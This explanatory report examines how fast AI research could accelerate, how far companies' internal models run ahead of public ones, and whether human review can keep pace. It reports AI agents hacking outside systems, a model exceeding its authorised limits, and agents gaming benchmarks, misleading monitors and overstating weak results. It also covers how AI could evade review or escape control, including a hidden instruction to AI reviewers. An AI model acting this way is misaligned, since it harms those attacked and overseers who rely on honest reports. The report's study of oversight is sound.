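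In an interview with Patel (2025), *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If models need a different way of learning, the question is whether AI that learns slowly can invent AI that learns quickly. Forethought thinks it probably can, since human brains show that efficient learning is possible. AI could search for better training algorithms, learn more from what it reads while working, generate its own practice data or try entirely new designs.

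A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter objected that good judgement about a constantly changing field may require learning from only a few examples. If so, AI might be unable to drive a self-sustaining acceleration until someone had solved the problem of learning from so few examples. Forethought answers that AI could make up for slow learning by working quickly, in large numbers and with constant checking.

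If the reader is right, the explosion starts later. But by then the AI would already be a quick learner, and could pick up medicine, business or politics soon afterwards. A later start could therefore mean less time between the explosion and its effects on everyone else.

### Work that nobody has recorded

An AI that learns quickly still needs data to learn from. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that the relevant data don't exist for most work outside programming. The internet is full of advice on running a company or negotiating, but it contains few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Reed compares learning from this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself.

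AI could try to simulate the missing experience, but Reed doubts that it could tell whether the simulation was any good. He points out that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in a well-known programming benchmark. An isolated AI might keep raising its scores without getting better at the real job. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows exactly which product customers will prefer until they can buy the products, so a simulator can't look up the answer.

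Reed, a former GovAI researcher, thinks missing data would slow AI research too. He told Transformer that people learn to run huge computing clusters, coordinate projects and make chips partly through experience they never write down. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Chipmaking matters less for a software-driven explosion, but managing clusters and projects is part of AI research.

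Forethought replies that critics confuse a trained model with the method used to train it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero produced networks that mastered both games. Similarly, the transformer was designed for text but now also handles images and sound, and people can learn algebra even though human learning evolved long before algebra existed. So a good learning method developed on digital tasks may well work elsewhere.

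AlphaZero still had to practise Go, but it could play millions of games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Self-driving cars can practise in simulators too, but their developers have needed decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. A learning method that works for surgery or diplomacy would still require practice in those fields.

Forethought thinks companies could collect the necessary experience quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI could learn from over 300 years of experience in each job. Many employers would refuse, because their data give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to pay them enough to persuade them, or to promise that an AI trained on one company's data will work only for that company. It guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.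 Sceptics interviewed by Transformer expect the necessary advances to take longer, perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues add this disagreement to the feedback model by splitting AI capabilities in two. Narrow capabilities help improve AI algorithms, while broad capabilities are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore keep getting better at raising benchmark scores and making training more efficient while its abilities in biology, business or politics improved slowly.

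Suppose that each 1% improvement in algorithms makes further algorithmic progress 0.2% faster. Suppose also that each 1% improvement makes the next one 0.3% less useful for broad capabilities, because the AI lacks data about the outside world. Broad capabilities then grow about 0.1% more slowly with each improvement, even as AI research accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than one in broad capabilities, although their rough calibration suggests that neither has begun. Even a narrow acceleration could bring rapid progress in any field where results are easy to check, including mathematics, software and parts of chemistry. It might produce new materials and solve famous maths problems while messier fields changed little.

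Narrow progress could also become broader. An AI trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from a few examples while it works. It could then start learning other jobs much faster.

### One window for control, another for the wider world

If narrow capabilities come first, the first of two deadlines is the point after which people can no longer control the research process. An AI could get there without understanding politics or medicine. Success at hacking is easy to check, since an attack either gets into a computer or doesn't, so AI could become extremely good at it in the same closed loop. Such a system might escape long before it could run a business.

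The second deadline is for preparing hospitals, employers and governments for AI that can do most of their work. Suppose people lose control of the research process nine months after full automation, just as the explosion ends. On Forethought's guess, AI could do most work in competitive industries by month 21. On the longer estimates in Transformer, that would take at least another five years. A law that takes two years to pass would miss the first deadline in both cases. It would miss the second by three months on Forethought's guess, but pass years before it on the longer estimates.

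Anyone who waits for signs in the economy could miss the first deadline, because productivity and employment might look almost normal even after AI research had become too fast to control. The longer window could also shrink suddenly if the automated researchers found a way for AI to learn from few examples.

Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do internally. That would follow if an AI without outside experience were mostly harmless, but his argument about missing data is much stronger for running a large company than for breaking into computers. If he is right about the wider economy, the people and institutions that hold its data have more power than they realise. A hospital can refuse to share its records, and a government can set conditions for access to public data. But neither can slow AI research this way once it runs on data from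 AI companies' own experiments.

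## How far could a company's internal AI run ahead unseen?

A company that learns from its own experiments can keep improving its AI without customers. It can use a new model for AI research as soon as the model is useful, and release it months later or not at all. Researchers use the term "internal deployment" for a company's use of its own AI systems in its own work.

A company's internal model is often newer than anything the public can use, and it may also be less restricted. Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters and usage limits. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal research system may also be able to read the company's code, change experiments and start training runs, which customers' copies can't do.

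If an intelligence explosion begins with such a system, outsiders will lose part of the window before any evidence reaches them.

### Why a company might keep its best models to itself

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies would increasingly use their most advanced systems only internally. An AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers are its researchers. If a system let hundreds of them do the work of tens of millions, the company might gain more by using it than by selling access.

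Selling access would also give competitors the same help. Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" race, in which the company furthest ahead can use its AI to extend its lead. That company would then have good reason to show its rivals as little as possible. Safe Superintelligence already says that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it will probably keep everything it builds before then in-house.

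Stix and colleagues also worry that companies test internal systems less thoroughly than those they release. Companies do much of their testing because a release is coming, and without one, staff may discover what a system can do only by using it. A deceptive system could then influence the training of its successors without anyone noticing, or the company could gain enormous power before courts and legislatures knew there was anything to check. Stix and colleagues concluded that the time to make policy on internal deployment might soon run out.

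They wrote this in April 2025 and acknowledged having little public evidence about what companies do internally. Their forecast has only partly come true. Companies are releasing models faster than ever, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report from October 2026. But companies also hold back some of their best models.

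### What a four-month delay would hide

Suppose outsiders judge AI by the models they can use, and a company releases each model four months after starting to use it internally. At today's pace, software quality doubles in a little over four months, so the company's internal software is nearly twice as good as what the public can use.

In Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, progress gradually accelerates after full automation, and the software doubles in quality about four and a half times in the last four months before the tenfold mark. With the same four-month delay, the internal software would then be about 23 times as good as the public's.

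Outsiders would also learn of full automation four months late, leaving them 13 of the 17 months before progress reached ten times its starting pace. If a faster start cut the 17 months to under four months, or even under eight weeks, progress would reach that pace before the public could use the first system able to do all AI research.

### How long models have stayed inside

The table combines older examples from Stix and colleagues with more recent ones:

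| System | Inside the company | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | from 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| An Anthropic model that an employee called as capable as ChatGPT | by May 2022 | ChatGPT itself came out on 30 November 2022 | about 6 months before a public equivalent |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, which imitates voices | finished in late 2022 | early 2024 | over a year |
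| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | by 7 August 2026 | from 3 September 2026 | at least 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | trained by July 2026 | none by 5 November | 14 to 18 weeks so far |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | trained by August or September 2026 | none by 5 November | 5 to 14 weeks so far |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | trained by September or October 2026 | none by 5 November | up to 9 weeks so far |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a minimum. In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had paused internal work with the model where its controls were too weak, so staff must have been using it already. The last three rows come from METR's study of Anthropic, as reported by The Indian Express, and use code names such as "Model 2". The end of training only roughly indicates when staff started using these models, since a company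 may test a model first or try out unfinished versions.

Results from outside testers can also take weeks to reach the public. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks later.

Outsiders can know about a system without being able to examine it, as was the case with two other OpenAI models. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, and had kept the model for further training. The unreleased model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts had been in use since September at the latest, a month before the manuscripts appeared.

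Withholding a model from release for safety reasons protects the public from it. But if the company keeps using the model for its own research, the decision also widens the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can see.

Unreleased models have also made it harder to tell from outside how fast AI is improving. Anthropic reported in its published documentation for Haiku 5.5 that the company's progress had sped up 1.7-fold. METR estimated 1.9-fold because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Once the internal models are included, one can no longer argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could still have argued this.

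On 5 November, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the public found out 16 weeks after 15 July.

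### What companies have to report

Kwon and Casper looked at how four sets of rules, three already adopted and one only proposed, deal with internal deployment. This is how they read them in January 2026:

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, except for systems built and used only for scientific research | A new assessment after a "material" change, but the company decides what is material |
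| California's SB 53 | Yes, but the law doesn't define key terms such as "extensively" | Quarterly summaries of internal use, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms, and only in New York | Quarterly summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| The proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Regulators could enforce it only after an external release | Code, data and weights on request |

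One of the three gaps Kwon and Casper find is that it is often unclear whether a rule applies. For example, nobody has settled where exempt research ends and regulated use begins, so an AI system that does AI research could be hard to classify.

Another problem is that the rules were designed for products released in distinct versions, but a company can change an internal system every day. Neither state law defines which changes require a new disclosure before the next quarterly summary. A change made just after one summary could therefore go unreported for three months, which is longer than the acceleration takes in the fastest calculation above.

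Regulators also have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist. Under the proposed federal law, they could demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The two state laws require companies to submit confidential summaries of the risks but not the underlying test data, and neither law provides for anyone to verify the summaries.

Chan and colleagues add that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. So a company could comply with a rule without revealing how much of its research is done by AI. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report this share, along with the pace of algorithmic progress and their procedure for deciding when to use an internal system more widely. They also suggest independent tests before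 internal deployment, when most of the window to act might remain.

Existing law may cover more internal AI use than these gaps suggest. Stix and colleagues reviewed over 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them, "deploy" could include use within a company. But a regulator that relied on this reading might have to defend it in court, and the case could easily outlast the window to act.

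Other dangerous industries rely less on companies to disclose what they are doing. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. Drug companies must submit their plans for a trial before it starts.

### How two incidents came to light

The first incident became public within days. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report.

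The second incident took much longer to be reported. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face case. The site, a Medicare portal, was accessed on 18 June, but the Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September, 12 weeks later.

Hugging Face could see that someone had attacked it, and it announced the attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Faster research inside a company's own data centre has no victim to report it. These two delays are therefore better evidence of how companies handle incidents than of how long they could hide an acceleration, which might be longer.

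### What makes a lead hard to hide

OpenAI and Anthropic need income because they spend heavily on chips. Both may soon sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and investors will want to see products that people pay for. A company could sell an older model while using a better one itself, but only as long as no rival sells something better than the older model.

Close competition shortens the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones. If two companies are about equally advanced, the one that holds back its best model may lose customers to the other, and any release shows the public roughly what both can do. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 finding by Edwards and Emberson that open models, which anyone can download and run, lag about four months behind the best closed ones. If that comparison is with closed models on the market, open models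 may lag further behind the ones companies use internally. The public also learns little from competition about models that all the leading companies are holding back at the same time.

Secrets also leak. Journalists found out about the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and about private negotiations over outside evaluators. But a leak usually reveals only that a model or a dispute exists, and a government considering drastic action would want measurements.

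Staff could provide those, at some risk to their careers. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to the CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, says his former colleagues are "afraid to speak". California's law protects some employees who report risks, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law.

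### Are the promised evaluators in place?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Over 100 researchers and others then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), to ask that evaluators have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company.

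The companies were more cautious in private. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report. They feared that evaluators would give away trade secrets. But outsiders may most need to know the same information that would most help a rival, such as what is speeding up research.

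Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can object in public.

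In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that METR's study of the pace of research at the company began before this arrangement and is separate from it. He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made the study harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

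METR started work at Anthropic on 12 August and published its report 12 weeks later, on 5 November. In the fastest calculation above, the pace of progress would have risen tenfold before such a report came out.

OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
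- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These checks are useful, and some cover unreleased models. But none of the four organisations is assigned to measure how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, so they might miss an acceleration if the models behaved well.

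Their access is also narrower than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

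Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, but it can suggest others. It can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also reports that OpenAI later published data on how well its successive models predict text, which could help outsiders follow its progress.

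### Weeks, months or longer?

The evidence best supports a hidden lead of a few months. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for about half a year, and at least one of Anthropic's current internal models had been finished for over three months when METR's report appeared. The known gap for GPT-6 Astra is only four weeks, but the true gap may be longer. The one example of more than a year is Voice Engine, a specialised product that would contribute little to AI research.

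A company's internal AI looks unlikely to get several years ahead of its public models while the company has close rivals and needs customers. This would become more plausible if the company pulled far ahead of its rivals, or if AI improved the company's finances so much that it no longer depended on sales. Stix and colleagues describe this possibility, but no leading company has clearly reached that point.

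A hidden lead of a few months matters more when AI progress is faster. Losing four months would be a minor problem if people could still change course for two and a half years after the first signs of acceleration, but if they had only six months from full automation, it would leave them two. Embedded evaluators could reduce the delay to weeks, but they would have to continuously measure the pace of research and publish the results, which neither company has yet arranged.

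## Could automated research outpace human review?

The fourth premise of the argument for a short window is that the output of AI systems doing research grows as they become more numerous and faster, while the hours that qualified people have to review it hardly grow. Training an engineer who can judge such work takes years. Evaluators working inside an AI company, like its own staff, can check only as much work as they have time for.

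Suppose the reviewers can only just keep up at the start, and output then doubles every month. After three months there is eight times as much work, so they can check one eighth of it. After six months they can check less than 2%. A tool that doubled every reviewer's speed would delay this decline by one month.

The unchecked work also piles up. In the first month, the company produces as much work as its reviewers can check in a month. That amount doubles every month, so after six months the company has produced work that takes 63 months to check. The reviewers have checked six months' worth by then, and the rest would take them almost five years.

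The premise would fail if people needed to check only a small part of the output, or if AI could reliably do most of the checking.

### What happened at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

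The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5-fold. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
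| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so nearly all the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or left to AI reviewers.

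The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. The share that developers merged into the product drifted from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. But a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and neither measure captures code that works today but is hard to maintain later. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

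The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helps most, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would. Output also took ten months to double, not one. Even at that pace, review fell behind, and the company carried on for months without a visible crisis that might have made it stop.

AI developers may have gone further. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, says that people at Anthropic already step in only by exception. When Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" a task, a person has supervised the work and approved the result,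 but need not have understood it.

Public evidence from open-source software suggests the same. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects close without explicit review.

All of this is about code, which is only part of AI research. Someone also has to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and whether its result means what it seems to mean.

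### How much research still needs a person?

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents had needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If a company ran 100,000 such tasks a day and half of them needed ten minutes of someone's time, the interventions would take over 1,000 people a full eight-hour workday.

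A falling intervention rate could mean that the agents needed less help or that people had stopped looking closely. The rate also doesn't show whether a person who intervened understood the code or only saw a bad result and asked the agent to try again, as Bodkin and colleagues point out.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to do the research and write a paper, with $3,000 for model use and further credits for chips. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

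They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, and the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

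Two projects are a small sample, more capable models have come out since, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. But the rejections suggest that good research may grow much more slowly than the amount of text and code. This makes an explosion less likely in the near term. The reviewers' job may not get easier, though, because they still have to find the good work among the bad.

Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because grading each one properly took days of expert time. An expert who needs two days to judge six days of an agent's work can keep up with only three agents.

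Quicker human review is also unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently assess the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. A company that had a person review every decision but gave them only a few minutes for each might catch very few mistakes.

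### Mathematicians and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematics releases suddenly gave experts far more work than they could check. In August 2026, the company published ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, each with a computer-checkable proof in Lean. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

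On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, selected from its unreleased model's work on about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. The list of abstracts alone is about 40 pages long.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and corrected 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three contained a sign error, and the other two relied on the part that the error invalidated. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

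Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the ones without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some of the writing is so poor that experts can't follow it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician told a colleague he would have thrown away the paper on one of his favourite problems if he had received it as a journal editor.

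So there are probably more flawed manuscripts than the 17 that were withdrawn or corrected. The release was still useful, since mathematicians can use even an unreliable list of solutions to hundreds of open problems to decide where to look. But a company that used each result as soon as it appeared, as in a fast research loop, would have built on some of the errors before anyone found them.

### What formal proofs can check

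Where they apply, formal proofs are the best answer to the review problem. A computer can check a finished Lean proof without the fatigue that affects human reviewers, and AI can write the proof too. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

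Someone still has to make sure the computer checked the right thing. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, but mathematicians who study the paper are reading an argument that no computer has verified.

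Lean also can't check whether an idea is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

The biggest limitation of formal proof is that AI research mostly advances through experiments. Researchers could formally prove that a faster program always gives the same output as a slower one, but they can't prove that a new training method will make a large model more honest, because nobody can state that claim precisely enough.

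### Letting tests choose what people read

Tests can cover much more of AI research than proofs can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and making up facts. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model on one chip for about 30 minutes, received a score on several benchmarks, and used the result to choose what to try next.

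For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't fair. The safety researchers couldn't see their ideas' scores and use them to make improvements, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

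The agents produced 1,601 methods across all experiments, far more than people could have rerun to check, so Chen and colleagues automated much of the review. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results. Two AI monitors then read the code, one to look for forbidden shortcuts and the other to check that it matched the description. Chen and colleagues also hid the benchmark questions from the agents, along with the existence of one additional benchmark.

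A later AI check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported for the problems came from these attempts.

The experiment shows why people might not have to check everything. Reading only the best of every 150 methods would cut their workload 150-fold. If output doubled every month, this would let them keep up for about seven more months.

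But the method with the highest score is also the most likely to have benefited from luck or a fault in the test. People would have to examine the winners more carefully than average work, so the real saving would be less than 150-fold.

This approach also works only for problems that somebody can already measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous behaviour may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, or may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Capabilities are usually easier to measure. A company that relied on tests could therefore improve its AI's capabilities faster than its safety, even if it put the same effort into both.

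### Can AI review AI?

Only AI reviewers can grow in number as fast as automated researchers, because the same chips can run both. They can also review well. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to get AI reviews of their papers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human graders found later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of doing better research, and their papers still failed.

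A bigger problem is that the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the researcher. Suppose each reviewer misses one serious error in ten. If two reviewers miss errors independently, one error in a hundred gets past both. If they are copies of the same model and miss exactly the same errors, one in ten gets through however many copies review the work. Real models are somewhere in between. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating. A different company's model would have been a more independent check.

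*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such shared mistakes could ruin AI safety research even if no AI tries to deceive anyone. Much of this research involves vague questions whose answers can't be reliably tested. People and AI could overlook the same error and then train a more powerful system, wrongly believing it was safe.

An AI that tried to deceive its reviewer might also succeed. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure. The text, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, asked for a good review. A person wrote that instruction, but an AI doing research could hide a subtler one in its code or notes. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so their 2.4% figure is weak evidence of how often a more determined AI would cheat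 successfully.

Reviewing a more capable AI is even harder. The mathematician who wrote for Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts, and its answer described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". The weaker model might have found a real error or misjudged a correct proof, and only an expert could tell which. Chan and colleagues say that reliable oversight by AI remains an unsolved problem and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

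### If companies insist on human review

As long as AI needs people to choose good questions and recognise bad results, a company that stops reviewing will get worse research. Full automation removes this constraint, so people then review the work only if the company chooses to let them or the law requires it.

If a company insisted that qualified people understand every important change before it is adopted, adding AI researchers would soon stop speeding up research. Review would limit the overall speed-up, just as waiting for experiments does. If review takes a tenth of research time today, research could become at most ten times faster. The company could still have its reviewers check only the most valuable improvements, but its workforce would no longer grow with every improvement in software.

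OpenAI is treating one of its mathematical results roughly this way. In October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

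Waiting for human review does little harm when no other research depends on the result. The delay would matter much more if the result were a better training method and a rival might start using something similar next week. One of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 for Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, predicted that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". The study by He and colleagues supports this prediction, since the company they followed let much of its growing workload bypass its human reviewers, even though it was only trying to double its output.

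### If companies drop it

Without human review, research can go as fast as experiments and chips allow, but errors can spread. Suppose each result has a 1% chance of containing a serious error that nobody notices, and each result builds on the one before. After 100 results, there is a 63% chance that the chain contains at least one such error.

Researchers would notice many of these errors. If a faulty training method makes the next model worse at programming, its test scores fall and the researchers look for the cause. False results would also waste computing power on experiments that lead nowhere, so dropping review would save less time overall than the review itself takes. But an error that makes a model slightly more willing to deceive people may not lower any score. The mistakes most likely to go unnoticed are in whatever the company doesn't measure, and these could include the ones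 that matter most for controlling the models.

People would also become worse at reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. A company that stopped reviewing for six months couldn't just start again when something went wrong, because its staff would be out of practice and, if output had grown as in the earlier example, more than five years behind.

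Dropping review could close the window early. Managers might still have the authority to stop the research, but not understand it well enough to know that they should, or which part to undo. They could still shut everything down, but that would be hard to justify without clear evidence of a problem.

### Checking a sample

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking a company's work selectively, through "comprehension audits". Independent auditors would pick an important piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. Someone on the team would need to understand in depth how it is designed and what the code does, though nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work, and couldn't release anything that depends on it, until it passed. Repeated failures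 would lead to wider restrictions.

Sampling helps because the number of pieces checked needn't grow with the total. If 2% of the work has a serious flaw that a careful auditor would recognise, checking 100 randomly chosen pieces gives an 87% chance of finding at least one, whether the company produced 10,000 pieces or ten million. This would be enough to show that a research programme had become careless, and the stopping rule would then delay the programme.

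Random checking is much less useful against a rare error or deliberate sabotage. If one piece of work in 10,000 is harmful, checking 100 at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. Auditors could improve their odds by concentrating on the changes that could do the most damage, such as those to training methods, security and the monitoring of AI agents. But they would need to know in advance which kinds of changes are dangerous, and an AI trying to avoid them could make its harmful changes elsewhere.

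## Has the acceleration begun, and would it give earlier warning?

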